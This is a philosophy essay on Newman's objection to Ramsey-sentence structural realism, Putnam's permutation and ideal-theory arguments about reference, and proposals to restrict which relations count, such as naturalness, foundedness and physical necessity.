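One unobservable object, e, is enough to make this true. Let C be the property that only e has, and let I hold between e and a and nowhere else. e need not be charged, and it could be inside b or a light year away from both objects. If there were no unobservable objects, nothing could bear I to a, and the sentence would be false. Once we know which of the two objects is magnetic, we learn from the Ramsey sentence only that at least one unobservable object exists.

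A rival theory says that a thing is magnetic if and only if *nothing* charged is in it. Its Ramsey sentence is also true, since we can let C hold of e again and let I hold between e and b. The two theories contradict each other, but their Ramsey sentences are both true of the same world. This is an instance of a result by the philosopher Jane English, who proved that two Ramsey sentences can be incompatible only if at least one of them has a false observational consequence.

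Zahar is not troubled by this, and compares it to the way a mathematical set can have both an algebraic and a topological structure. For a structural realist who wants to say more, he suggests the principle, which he finds in Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein, that the more unified of two theories reflects the real structure of the world. We could then believe in Einstein's theory of gravitation and not in a contrived version that makes the same predictions in Euclidean space. This would take a structural realist beyond constructive empiricism. But the Ramsey sentence of the contrived theory is still true, so a structural realist who denies that it describes the *real* structure must mean that some relations are real and others are not, and neither theory's Ramsey sentence contains that claim.

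The requirement about number may look like a modest realist commitment, since a constructive empiricist does not have to believe in unobservable objects at all, but it is a strange one for someone who hoped to learn about physics. Ketland points out that when a structuralist of this kind says the world has the structure of the space-time of special relativity, they claim only that it contains at least as many objects as there are real numbers. Anyone who believes in mathematics already accepts this if real numbers count as unobservable objects, as they do in his framework.

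### Does observation supply the missing content?

Worrall and Zahar reply that the objection overlooks the observational words. In 2007 Worrall summarized the objection as the charge that a Ramsey sentence is "a mere cardinality constraint", which would make it true of any universe with enough objects. Zahar accepts this charge against a theory with no observational words. He thinks Russell invited it by using observation to infer a purely structural description of the world and then discarding the observational part. In Zahar's view, Russell should have proposed hypotheses containing both observational and theoretical words, and kept the observational ones fixed.

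Zahar's example is a theory on which every F is T and every T is K, where F and K are observational and T is theoretical. We might read F as "swings to the north when hung from a thread", T as "is magnetized" and K as "picks up iron filings". The Ramsey sentence is true if some set contains every F and only Ks. If there is such a set, every F is a K. Conversely, if every F is a K, the set of Fs is such a set. So the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to "everything that swings north picks up iron filings", and a single bar that swings north but doesn't pick up iron filings refutes it.

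This answers the charge as Worrall stated it, but *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* also rejects that version, because Ketland's theorem contradicts it. The paper's objection is that a structural realist who believes only Ramsey sentences believes almost exactly what a constructive empiricist believes. Zahar has shown that Ramsey sentences have content, but a constructive empiricist who accepts the theory already believes that content, including that every observable thing that swings north picks up iron filings.

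Zahar's second argument is against the claim that the Ramsey sentence adds nothing of substance to its observational basis. Even if a list named every observable object in the world and correctly stated that each is both F and K, it would not follow logically that every F is K, because there might be further objects. If we count the generalization as part of the observational basis, he says, Demopoulos and Friedman's thesis amounts only to the claim that the Ramsey sentence follows from itself.

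The argument works against an empiricist who believes only reports about particular objects. Van Fraassen's empiricist believes more, since empirical adequacy covers generalizations about everything observable. Since Zahar's list names every observable object, any exception to the generalization would have to be unobservable. If F and K apply only to observable things, there can be no such exception, and the facts about observable things settle whether the Ramsey sentence is true. But if F and K can also apply to unobservable things, the Ramsey sentence goes beyond what a constructive empiricist believes. A structural realist therefore has some reason to ask whether observational words apply only to observable things.

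### Words that cross the boundary

Ketland himself gives an example that suggests they do not. My thumb is part of my hand, some blood cells are parts of my thumb, and some molecules are parts of those cells. The thumb and hand are both observable, the cells and thumb are a mixed case, and the molecules and cells are both unobservable. "Part of" seems to mean the same thing in all three cases, but a language with two sorts of variable needs a different predicate for each, and Ketland's Ramsey sentence keeps only the one that applies to thumbs and hands. He calls this splitting an oddity of the framework and attributes it to the empiricist's wish for a sharp line between observation and theory.

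In *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, Cruse (2005) denies both that Ramsey sentences are trivially satisfied and that structural realism, in its most defensible form, collapses into anti-realism. According to Ketland, Cruse argues, among other things, that mixed predicates should count as observational and keep their meaning.

This makes a difference in the case of the magnet. If "in" keeps its meaning and only "charged" becomes a variable, the Ramsey sentence is "there is a property C such that a thing is magnetic if and only if something that has C is in it". This sentence is true if and only if something in a is not in b. Suppose some property C fits. Since a is magnetic and b is not, something that has C is in a and nothing that has C is in b, so something in a is not in b. Conversely, if something in a is not in b, we can let C be the property of being that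 thing.

This claim is about unobservable things but not about their number, since a million particles would not make it true if they were all in b. A constructive empiricist has no reason to believe it, even if he is sure that a is magnetic and b is not.

We can measure how much the claim excludes by counting arrangements of unobservable objects. Each object may be charged or not, and it may be in a, in b, in both (if they overlap) or in neither. One object therefore has eight arrangements, two have 64 and ten have over a billion. The table gives the number or share of arrangements in which each sentence is true when a is magnetic and b is not.

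| Sentence | One unobservable object | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory itself | 1 of 8 | 11 of 64 | about 5% |
| Ramsey sentence that keeps "in" | 2 of 8 | 28 of 64 | about 94% |
| Ramsey sentence that keeps neither word | 8 of 8 | 64 of 64 | 100% |

If "in" is kept, the Ramsey sentence still excludes most of what the theory excludes when there is one unobservable object, but almost none of it when there are ten, because with more objects it is more likely that at least one is in a and not in b. Real magnets contain an enormous number of particles. If a and b are separate objects, the Ramsey sentence requires only that a is not empty. The Ramsey sentence of the rival theory, on which magnetic things contain nothing charged, requires something in b that is not in a, so both Ramsey sentences are still true of two ordinary objects side by side.

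Ketland answers Cruse with a modified theorem. If the mixed predicates keep their meaning, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the world in its mixed relations as well as its observational ones. He grants that this condition involves facts about unobservable things. But the relations that hold purely among unobservable things are as unconstrained as before, so he thinks Cruse's reply "achieves little".

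That verdict is right for the magnet but too harsh as a general rule, because the result depends on which mixed predicates a theory has. Suppose one of them gives the distance between an unobservable particle and an observable landmark at a given time. Distances from four landmarks that do not lie in one plane fix a position in space. A structural realist who keeps this predicate can therefore make claims about every particle's position and motion, which cover much of physics.

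A structuralist who keeps relations such as "in" or "a metre from" has to understand what it means for a particle that nobody can perceive to be a metre from a table. Keeping these relations, like adopting Newman's remedy of causal proximity, means giving up the doctrine that only structure is known. *Some Model-Theoretic Remarks on the Ramsey Sentence*, a later reply to Ketland, similarly concludes that, with some adjustments, Ramsey sentences can express a position between realism and instrumentalism, but that "structuralism" is a poor name for it.

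Even then, a theoretical predicate constrains the world only through its links to words that keep their meaning. Suppose we add to the theory of magnets that any two charged things repel each other. If "repel" becomes a variable, the addition changes nothing, because we can let the variable stand for the relation that holds between any two things that have C. If we also add that things which repel each other move apart, and "move apart" keeps its meaning, the new law does exclude something, because we must now be able to choose C so that the things that have it move away from one another. But the Ramsey sentence doesn't require C to be charge. Any other set of particles would do equally well if its members were in the right places and moved in the right way.

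Ketland sees only one way to avoid this, which is to restrict the variables to natural relations. Melia and Saatsi, in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), also deny that structural realists must build Ramsey sentences the way the proof assumes, though they warn that related arguments are harder to block.

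## Putnam's model-theoretic argument about reference

Every remedy so far relies on some word keeping its meaning. Newman wanted a directly known relation such as causal proximity, and a Ramsey sentence keeps words such as "clicks". The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what makes any word refer to one thing rather than another.

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so most people would deny that it has drawn him. Resemblance is therefore not enough for reference. It isn't necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" looks nothing like the man. The ant's lack of intention may explain why it hasn't drawn Churchill, but intending a line to stand for him already requires the ability to think about him, and Putnam argues that thoughts and mental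 images have no more built-in connection with objects than lines in the sand do.

Logicians describe the connection between words and things with an *interpretation*, which assigns an object to each name and a relation in extension to each predicate. A string of words is true or false only under some interpretation. The *intended interpretation* assigns to the words what speakers mean by them, such as cats to "cat". Putnam gave two arguments that realists cannot explain what singles out the intended interpretation. The first takes an interpretation and changes what the words refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence. The second constructs an interpretation under which a given theory is true.

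### Shuffling the objects

Suppose there are only three objects, a cat called Tibbles, a mat and a cherry, and the cat is on the mat. Now let the cherry replace the cat, the cat replace the mat, and the mat replace the cherry. Wherever a word applied to an object, it now applies to that object's replacement.

| Word | Intended interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | the cat | the cherry |
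| "cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "on" | (cat, mat) | (cherry, cat) |

"Tibbles is on a mat" is true under both interpretations. Under the shuffled one, this is because "Tibbles" refers to the cherry, "mat" applies to the cat, and "on" applies to the cherry and the cat in that order. The cherry's actual location doesn't matter. "Something is on a cherry" is false under both, since no pair in either extension of "on" ends with the object that "cherry" applies to.

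The same trick works for any domain. A *permutation* is a one-to-one pairing of a domain with itself. Let π be a permutation, and let π(x) be the object that replaces x. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and each predicate now stands for its pushed-forward relation. No sentence changes its truth value, which we can show by starting with the simplest sentences.

1. Take a sentence that applies a two-place predicate to the names of x and y. Under the new interpretation it is true exactly when the pushed-forward relation holds between π(x) and π(y). By definition, this is so exactly when the old relation held between x and y. Predicates with more or fewer places work in the same way.
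2. The truth value of a sentence formed with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which are the same as before.
3. "Something is F" is true if at least one object satisfies F. Every object is π(x) for exactly one x, and π(x) satisfies F under the new interpretation exactly when x did under the old one. So something satisfies F now exactly when something did before. The same goes for "everything is F".

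Repeating these steps covers every sentence of a first-order language.

Three objects have six permutations, and two of them move every object. Either of these two changes what every word in the table refers to. With ten objects that can be distinguished in the language, there are 3,628,800 interpretations that agree on the truth value of every sentence, and 1,334,961 of them come from permutations that move every object.

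Newman's society of four is symmetric, so moving everybody one place round leaves "knows" with the same eight pairs, although each name now refers to the next person. Even if we had fixed the extension of "knows", then, we would not have fixed what the names refer to.

One might object that the two interpretations of "Tibbles is on a mat" agree only by luck. If Tibbles jumped off, the sentence would be false under the intended interpretation, but the shuffled one, which is just a list, would still make it true. Putnam therefore lets the reference of a word vary from one possible situation to another. His example is "a cat is on a mat", in which "on" keeps its usual meaning:

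- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words refer to what they usually do.
- If no cat is on a mat, "mat" refers to quarks, and nothing that "cat" refers to sits on a quark.

The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as the original. But in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries under the reinterpretation. Putnam proved that one can reinterpret a whole language in this way. So knowing the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation would not tell us that "cat" refers to cats.

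Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always introduces permutation arguments by discussing "operational" and "theoretical" constraints on reference. Operational constraints come from what people observe and measure, and theoretical ones are usually sentences that must be true. Permuting the referents of words satisfies both kinds of constraint, because it preserves the truth value of every sentence, including observation reports.

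A shuffle may not always make a real difference. In general relativity, for example, we can take a model of space-time, rearrange its points smoothly, and push its metric (which gives distances and durations) forward to the new positions. The two models differ in the metric at particular points but not in anything observable. Bradley and Weatherall (2021), in *Mathematical Responses to the Hole Argument*, defend the view that there is no real difference between them, because the language of the theory cannot express one. They also discuss a less clear case from Robert Rynasiewicz, in which a theory describes the suit, rank and order of the cards in a deck, and someone permutes the cards and pushes the predicates forward. Rynasiewicz holds that whether the two models represent different situations depends on whether we can identify the cards in some other way, such as by a mark on the back.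 Bradley and Weatherall agree that formal considerations alone don't settle this. Cats and cherries seem to be like marked cards, because people can tell them apart without consulting a theory. But if we describe how we do it, Putnam can also shuffle what the words in that description refer to.

### An ideal theory that could not be false

The permutation argument never turns a false sentence into a true one. Putnam's other argument does, and he aimed it at a view that he had once held himself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, his earlier realism had stressed that people with different theories can refer to the same things, but in 1976 his philosophy appeared to undergo a major shift. He now rejected what he called *metaphysical realism*, on which truth does not depend on what anyone could verify. A metaphysical realist holds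 that even a theory that is ideal by every human standard might be false, for example because we are all brains in a vat. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued against this as follows:

1. Let T be an ideal theory. It is consistent, simple and plausible, and it predicts every observation correctly. Suppose that the world has infinitely many parts and that T implies this.
2. Since T is consistent, it has a model.
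3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, it has a model with exactly as many objects as the world has parts.
4. Pair the objects of this model with the parts of the world and push the model's relations forward. This gives an interpretation, which Putnam calls SAT, under which T is true of the world.
5. SAT satisfies every operational and theoretical constraint, since T already agrees with every observation and SAT makes all of T true.
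6. If nothing else could make some other interpretation the intended one, there is no sense in which T might be false.

Only step 3 requires the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. Infinite sets come in different sizes. For instance, there are more real numbers than whole numbers, because no list numbered 1, 2, 3, … can include every real number. The theorem implies that if a first-order theory in an ordinary language has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size. So if the world has infinitely many parts, their exact number cannot prevent such a theory from fitting it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument hardly needs the theorem. Without it, Putnam would still have shown that an ideal theory can be wrong only about how many things there are, which Lewis finds incredible enough.

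Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, treats observation more carefully. He assumes a set of observable things and events, and requires words such as "red" and "touches" to apply to the right members of it. T has a name for each observable thing, so each has a counterpart in any model of T. We can replace the counterpart with the thing itself, after which "red" applies to exactly those observable things that are red. But Putnam notes that molecules too small to see may also touch each other, and his requirement does not determine which unobservable things "touches" applies to.

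This freedom makes his construction more permissive than Ketland's. In the example of the endless row of stones, the theory's Ramsey sentence was false because there were no further stones to serve as the charged ones. Putnam could let "stone" and "next" apply to unobservable things as well. If there are enough of these, they can act as the extra stones, which makes the theory true.

The constructive empiricist Bas van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, uses a very small language to show what the argument assumes. Its only non-logical word is "water". A theory in this language implies, for every number n, that at least n things are water and at least n things are not. If only finitely many things are water, the theory is false when "water" refers to water. To make it true, Putnam has to let "water" apply to infinitely many things that are not water. He can do this only if nothing fixes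 the reference of "water" except, say, the samples that people have actually classified.

Lewis calls the hidden assumption *global descriptivism* and contrasts it with a harmless local version. Suppose a detective thinks one person committed a series of murders, and calls that person "Jack the Ripper". The name refers to whoever fits that description, if anyone does. This works because the words in the description already refer to things. Global descriptivism applies the same method to the whole vocabulary at once, so that words refer to whatever would make our total theory true. No word then already has a reference that could limit the choice, so almost any world will contain something for the words to refer to.

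Given this assumption, any consistent theory, ideal or not, is true if there are enough objects. Lewis wonders why Putnam speaks only of ideal theories. He suggests that Putnam may take words to refer to whatever would make true the theory people would reach if they kept improving their present one forever. Lewis finds the conclusion so incredible that he treats the argument as a refutation of global descriptivism.

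### What Newman and Putnam put in doubt

Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, apart from some mathematical details. The table compares Newman's argument with both of Putnam's.

| | Newman | Permutation argument | Ideal-theory argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A structure W and a collection of the right size | An interpretation of a language | A consistent theory |
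| Pairing | The objects of W with the collection | The domain with itself | The objects of a model with the parts of the world |
| Relations pushed forward | Those of W | Those that the words stand for | Those of the model |
| Result | The collection has structure W under some relations | The words change reference, but no sentence changes its truth value | The theory is true under some interpretation |
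| What is in doubt | Whether "some relation has structure W" tells us anything | Whether truth values fix reference | Whether an ideal theory could be false |

Newman and Putnam use nearly the same mathematics for different purposes. Newman understood the claim that some relation has the structure W, and showed that it excludes almost nothing. He didn't doubt that "acquaintance" refers to acquaintance, so he could tell Russell to specify a relation, whereas Putnam asks how anyone can specify one.

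If the ideal-theory argument works, it undermines Newman's remedy. The claim that acquaintance arranges four people in a circle is informative only if "acquaintance" refers to acquaintance, rather than to whatever relation makes the claim true. The permutation argument does not undermine the remedy, because if acquaintance does not arrange the four people in a circle, the claim that it does is false under every permutation.

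A structural realist might even welcome the permutation argument. Zahar argues that Putnam's theses support structural realism, and denies that each component of a theory must refer to a separate item in the world for the theory to reflect reality. This is a reasonable response to permutations, which preserve the structure that the words describe, but a poor answer to the ideal-theory argument, in which the structure comes from the theory and the world need only contain enough objects. Zahar relies on observation to prevent this, and requires the reference of observational words to be fixed in advance. Putnam asks what fixes it, and argues that if the only operational constraint is that a theory predicts people's sensations correctly, even "cat" and "dog" refer to different things under different acceptable interpretations.

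### Causal links and "just more theory"

Cats make people say "cat" and cherries usually don't, which seems a good reason to deny that "cat" refers to cherries. Putnam himself had helped to develop *causal theories of reference*, along with Saul Kripke. On these theories, somebody first attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones and intend to use it for the same thing, so they can refer to it even if they can't describe it accurately. As Putnam points out, this assumes that the first speaker could single out the thing to be named. Gareth Evans suggested a more ambitious version, on which a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that people express with it. Most people's beliefs about electrons probably come from textbooks, so Evans also restricted the kinds of causal chain that count, to avoid implying that "electron" refers to textbooks.

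A causal theory of reference seems to rule out reinterpreting "cat" to refer to cherries, because cherries don't cause people's beliefs about cats. It also fits the case of the ant, whose line in the sand doesn't depict Churchill because the ant had never had anything to do with him. But Putnam replied that putting a causal theory of reference into our total theory is "just adding more theory", which we can reinterpret along with the rest.

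Suppose we add a fourth object to the example, an utterance of the word "cat" that Tibbles caused. "Causes" then applies to one pair, (cat, utterance). If we shuffle the cat, the mat and the cherry as before and leave the utterance alone, "causes" applies to (cherry, utterance) instead, and the sentence "a cat caused the utterance" is still true. Now suppose we define "refers" so that a word refers to the kind of thing that causes people to utter it. "'Cat' refers to cats" is then true under the shuffled interpretation too, although "cat" now applies to the cherry. Putnam argues that the definition helps fix what "cat" refers to only if "causes" already refers to causation.

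Michael Devitt objected to this in 1983, and Lewis developed the objection. A causal constraint requires an interpretation to assign to words the things that actually cause people to use them, rather than to make a *theory* of causation true. The shuffled interpretation assigns the cherry to "cat", but the cherry did not cause the utterance. The constraint therefore rules out the interpretation regardless of what it assigns to "causes", because reinterpreting that word doesn't change what caused the utterance.

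Lewis offers two explanations of why Putnam's answer nevertheless seems convincing. The first, which he takes from Devitt, is that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. Whatever constraint the realist describes, the sceptic can ask what gives the words in that description their reference. The realist can only describe the constraint again and so can never win the debate, but, as Lewis notes, the description may still be correct.

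The second explanation is that people like to think they decide what their words mean. Putnam wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If a constraint held only because we decided it should, that decision would be something we said or thought, and so part of our total theory. Lewis concludes that reference cannot depend entirely on our decisions, and that what we say and think does not settle what we refer to or even how that is to be settled.

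He also finds Putnam inconsistent. Putnam concedes that philosophers could escape the problem by positing a mysterious mental power to grasp objects directly, though he considers this bad science. But if a theory about causes is just more theory, so is a theory about grasping. And if grasping can connect a word to a thing without a description of how it does so, causation can too.

I think Devitt and Lewis are right that a constraint can hold without being described, so Putnam has not shown that causal theories fail. But their objection doesn't show that causation can fix reference. After the shuffle, "causes" stands for a different relation in extension, which holds between the cherry and the utterance, and a causal theory has to explain why reference follows causation rather than this relation. A natural answer is that the cat's presence explains why someone said "cat", and that without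 the cat they would have said something else. This is a good answer, but it depends on causation being better than its shuffled counterpart in some way that doesn't depend on us. Newman had dismissed the idea that some relations are important in themselves, whereas Lewis, who had doubts about causal theories, relied on natural properties for his own constraint.

Causal constraints also cannot fix the reference of words for things that have no effects. Putnam's main example in 1980 was set theory. The standard theory of sets implies that no list could include all the real numbers. Yet by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, the theory has a model whose objects could all be put in a list. The claim about real numbers is still true in this model because the model does not contain a list of all its real numbers. Most people would say that the real numbers in this model are not what they mean by "all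 the real numbers", but a causal theorist cannot explain why, since numbers have no effect on what people say.

Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. If two suspects fit the detective's description equally well, "Jack the Ripper" refers equally to both. He also argues that much of realism would survive even if Putnam's argument succeeded. There would still be a world that nobody made up, with many parts, and whether a theory was true *under a given interpretation* would still not depend on what anyone could verify. But too many interpretations would count as intended, so it would be too easy for a theory to be true.

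### Speaking one's own language

Lewis and Putnam both think that something must connect our language as a whole to the world, but they disagree about what does. Van Fraassen thinks it makes sense to ask what connects a language to the world only when the language is not our own.

Anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language can ask which of many interpretations is right, and van Fraassen grants that the recordings may not settle it. Similarly, a Dutch speaker learning English can ask in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for cats, and has to investigate to find out. But an English speaker who asks "Is 'cat' a word for cats?" already uses "cat" as a word for cats in asking the question, so she can only answer yes.

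Van Fraassen calls "'cat' denotes cats" a *pragmatic tautology*. An English speaker cannot coherently deny it, even though it is not a necessary truth, since English might have developed so that "cat" meant gnats. Van Fraassen compares denying it to saying that it is snowing in Peking but that one doesn't believe it is. Nobody can sensibly assert both, though both could easily be true.

He then presents Putnam with a dilemma. Putnam tells us to pair the objects of a model with the parts of the world. If we cannot describe the parts of the world, we cannot pick out any such pairing, even though many exist. Similarly, nobody can choose a north pole on a geometrical sphere, because nothing distinguishes one point from another. If we *can* describe the parts of the world, we can also say which interpretations are wrong. For example, an interpretation of English is wrong if it assigns anything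 but cats to "cat".

Putnam might reply that it doesn't matter whether anybody can pick out the pairing, so long as it exists. Van Fraassen answers that it then doesn't follow that T is true. We know only that T is true under some interpretation, and every such interpretation might assign the wrong things to some of T's words. Suppose T implies the English sentence "The total number of dinosaurs was a multiple of 17". Whatever interpretations there are, that sentence is true if and only if the total number of dinosaurs was a multiple of 17. If the number wasn't a multiple of 17, T is false, even if T is ideal.

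Putnam's own solution also appeals to how people use their language. He argues that if we knew everything about how to use a language, we wouldn't still need an interpretation for it. He thinks that to understand a sentence is to know how one would verify it. On this view, he can dismiss an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs simply because we don't intend the word to refer to dogs. But he gives up the idea that an ideal theory could be false, whereas van Fraassen's treatment of the dinosaurs keeps it. Van Fraassen's solution is better in this respect, because there must have been some number of dinosaurs even though nobody can count them all.

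Van Fraassen does not explain how "cat" came to refer to cats. He regards this as an empirical question about how people learn languages and how languages change, and sees no further question for philosophers. Lewis could fairly reply that scientists who study this question will need some idea of what they are looking for, and that it is likely to include causal links between cats and speakers. But speakers can use the word without knowing what the scientists find.

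Someone who gives up the ordinary use of a word cannot rely on this defence. Russell's strict doctrine left him no independent use of "causally continuous", and a structural realist who replaces "charged" with a variable and claims to know only the resulting Ramsey sentence has no independent use of "charged". The defence is open to Newman's amended theory if people understand what it means for two unperceived events to be close together, because they can then say that certain events are close together and be wrong. Newman doubted in his letter to Russell whether people do understand this. Van Fraassen's argument doesn't remove that doubt, because it starts from words that we already know how to use.

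## Restricting which relations count: naturalness, laws and founded relations

A structural realist who cannot name the relations among unobserved things can still claim that some relation *of a special kind* has the structure W, not merely that some relation or other has it. Newman asked whether such a restriction applies to unperceived events, and whether it excludes any structure. Later defenders have tried restricting the claim to relations that people can experience, to natural relations, or to relations that hold as a matter of law.

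### Relations that people can experience

Rudolf Carnap ran into the same difficulty in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928, known as the *Aufbau*). He wanted to define every concept of science from one relation among a single person's momentary experiences, which holds when the person remembers an earlier experience as partly similar to a later one. Because he also wanted scientific statements to be purely structural, he tried in sections 153 to 155 to eliminate even the name of this relation and describe it only by its pattern. But he saw that if we list the pairs of experiences that stand in this relation and consistently swap experiences throughout the list, we get another relation with the same pattern.

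To exclude the shuffled relations, Carnap called a relation in extension *founded* if it corresponds to an "experienceable, 'natural'" relation. He could then describe his basic relation as the only founded relation with the right pattern. Carnap suggested that this new concept is so general that we may perhaps count it as a basic concept of logic.

Bueno and Meier (2019) reject this suggestion in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*. They point out that the concept of an object is just as general but arguably isn't logical. Logical notions also hold universally, so they could not rule out any empirical situation.

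The example of the four dots makes the second point more exact. On Alfred Tarski's standard test, a notion is logical only if every permutation of the objects leaves it unchanged. Symmetry passes this test, because a symmetric relation remains symmetric however the objects are permuted. Foundedness does not, because swapping dots 2 and 3 turns being neighbours on the circle, a relation people can see, into the hourglass, which they cannot.

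No restriction that passes Tarski's test can help against Newman's objection, so a useful restriction must be non-logical. Suppose a class of relations passes the test and contains a relation that gives some domain the structure W. Every other relation with structure W on that domain results from permuting the objects in the first one, so the class contains all of them too. Whether the class contains a relation with structure W therefore depends only on W and the number of objects.

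Foundedness is a non-logical notion, and it excludes some structures. Carnap did not need to apply it to unperceived events, because his objects were experiences. Russell's objects included unperceived events, such as those inside the sun, and nobody can experience a relation between two such events.

Bueno and Meier treat foundedness as an empirical notion and offer three readings of "experienceable". A constructive empiricist can limit it to relations visible to the naked eye. A more liberal empiricist can add relations observed through instruments that work much as eyes do, and a realist can add whatever instruments detect. On the narrowest reading, the restriction does not extend to unobservable things. On the realist's reading it does, but "detect" then has to mean more than "correlate with", because in the magnet example the made-up relation between the particle e and the object a correlated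 perfectly with magnetism.

Bueno and Meier also think it helps to specify what a theory is about. Their example is a theory of collisions, with a finite set of particles, one instant before the collision and one after, and functions v and m that give each particle's velocity at each instant and its mass. They argue that because the domain consists of particles, it is no longer trivial that a suitable structure exists.

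But suppose the theory's law is that total momentum, mass times velocity added up over the particles, is the same at both instants. For any two billiard balls, however they move, v can assign each a velocity of zero at both instants, which makes total momentum zero both times. So some functions on the balls obey the law even if the balls' real motions violate it. The claim becomes informative when v has to be the balls' actual velocity, which we can measure. Bueno and Meier do require this, since they restrict v to experienceable relations, but then this restriction supplies the content, and naming the domain adds nothing.

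### Natural relations

Lewis's version relies on natural properties rather than on what anyone can experience. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that most sets of things are miscellaneous, but a small minority correspond to *natural* properties, which make the things that share them resemble one another and give them their causal powers. Mass and charge are typical candidates. Other properties are less natural the more complicated it is to define them from the perfectly natural ones.

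A year later Lewis used this idea to answer Putnam. He proposed that the correct interpretation of a language has to make most of its speakers' beliefs true and, as far as possible, assign natural properties and relations to their words. Putnam's shuffled interpretation does badly by this standard. Cherries are perhaps as natural a kind as cats, but "on" now stands for a relation between a cherry and a cat that have nothing to do with each other. Lewis did not regard the naturalness requirement as "just more theory", because an interpretation has to *be* natural, whatever it assigns to the word "natural".

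Naturalness meets Newman's demands well because it applies to particles that nobody has observed and can exclude a great deal. Suppose there are only fifty natural relations, and each is equally likely to have any distribution, independently of the others. With four objects, the chance that at least one of the fifty forms a circle is about 91 per cent. With ten objects, only 181,440 of the roughly 35 trillion possible distributions of a symmetric relation are circles, so the chance falls to about one in four million. Someone who claims that a natural relation arranges ten particles in a circle therefore runs a real risk of being wrong.

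It is harder to see how a structural realist could know which relations are natural. Smithson quotes Stathis Psillos, who argued that we can study the structure of natural relations once we have specified them, but that someone who starts with the structure "is in no position to tell" which relations are natural. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi add that people once took being green and being hot for natural properties, but these turned out to be disjunctive, meaning that different things have them because of quite different underlying properties. They worry that being an electron might also turn out to be disjunctive.

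Lewis later connected natural properties with fundamental causal powers, which suggests that physicists discover them by experiment. Smithson thinks this is controversial, and reports that Jonathan Schaffer doubts that physics discovers fundamental properties. Schaffer also describes a more modest conception, on which the natural properties are those that feature in our scientific understanding of the world. But the list of such properties changes, since it once included properties of the ether. It would also be an odd list for structural realists to rely on, because they deny having grounds to believe in the particular properties that scientists describe.

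A weaker restriction would be easier to apply. Melia and Saatsi consider allowing all *qualitative* properties, which concern what things are like, and excluding properties such as "being a, b or c", which merely list objects. On the circle of dots, this excludes nearly every relation. If being neighbours is the only relation we can use, any relation we define must treat all four dots alike, so it must be some combination of "the same dot", "neighbours" and "opposite". Only eight of the 65,536 two-place relations are such combinations, and the hourglass is not one of them.

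The restriction depends on the circle's symmetry, however. If dot 1 is red, we can define 1,024 relations. If dot 2 is also blue, no symmetry is left and we can define all 65,536. For example, we can now define the hourglass as linking two dots if they are opposite, or if one is red and the other is its neighbour that isn't blue, or if one is blue and the other is its neighbour that isn't red. Melia and Saatsi conclude that the restriction achieves little, because very few possible worlds are symmetrical enough. The physical world is probably not one of them, because it has so many particles in such varied surroundings. A structural realist therefore has to exclude properties with long, contrived definitions, which means going back to something like Lewis's degrees of naturalness.

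### "It is physically necessary that"

Melia and Saatsi themselves preferred to leave the variables unrestricted and to strengthen what a Ramsey sentence asserts about them. Scientists do not merely hold that two properties happen to go together. They hold that one depends on the other, or explains it, or is connected with it by law. Melia and Saatsi therefore add operators such as "it is physically necessary that". Their example is a sentence of the form

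> There is a property X such that it is physically necessary that a thing has X if and only if it has G.

In the magnet example, the new sentence would be that there are a property C and a relation I such that, as a matter of physical law, a thing is magnetic if and only if something with C bears I to it. We made the old sentence true by letting C apply only to the particle e and letting I link e to a, which was magnetic. Suppose a could have lost its magnetism through heating. In that situation, e would still be linked to a, but a would not be magnetic, so the fixed list of pairs does not make the new sentence true.

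But we can choose a different list for each situation. In situations where a is magnetic, let I link e to a, and in situations where a is not, let it link e to nothing. The same method works for any theory:

1. For every physically possible situation, find a model of the theory whose observable part matches that situation and which has the right number of objects.
2. Pair the model's objects with those of the situation, and push the model's theoretical relations forward.
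3. Let each variable stand for the patchwork relation that has, in each situation, the extension obtained there.

The theory then holds in every possible situation, so it holds necessarily. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016), a draft paper by Neil Dewar, proves this and credits the basic observation to Zanja Yudell. The operator requires the observable regularities to hold in every physically possible situation, not only in the actual one, but it adds almost nothing about unobservable things.

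Putnam built his reinterpretation of "cat" in the same way. The obvious remedy is to exclude patchworks, perhaps by requiring a single definition that works in every situation. The draft gives an example to show that this would help. One situation contains two things, one with property P and one with Q. Another contains three things, one with P, one with Q and one with neither. A patchwork property picks out the thing with P in the smaller situation and the thing with Q in the larger one, and according to the draft no formula defines it.

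The example fails because "has P if everything has P or Q, and otherwise has Q" defines the property exactly. No formula could define such a patchwork if the two situations matched in every respect, but we can write any difference we can describe into the definition. Excluding patchworks therefore requires a reason to prefer simple definitions to contrived ones. This supports Yudell (2010), who argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that Melia and Saatsi's operators effectively require the restriction on variables that the two had rejected, and that structural realists may be unable to do without natural properties.

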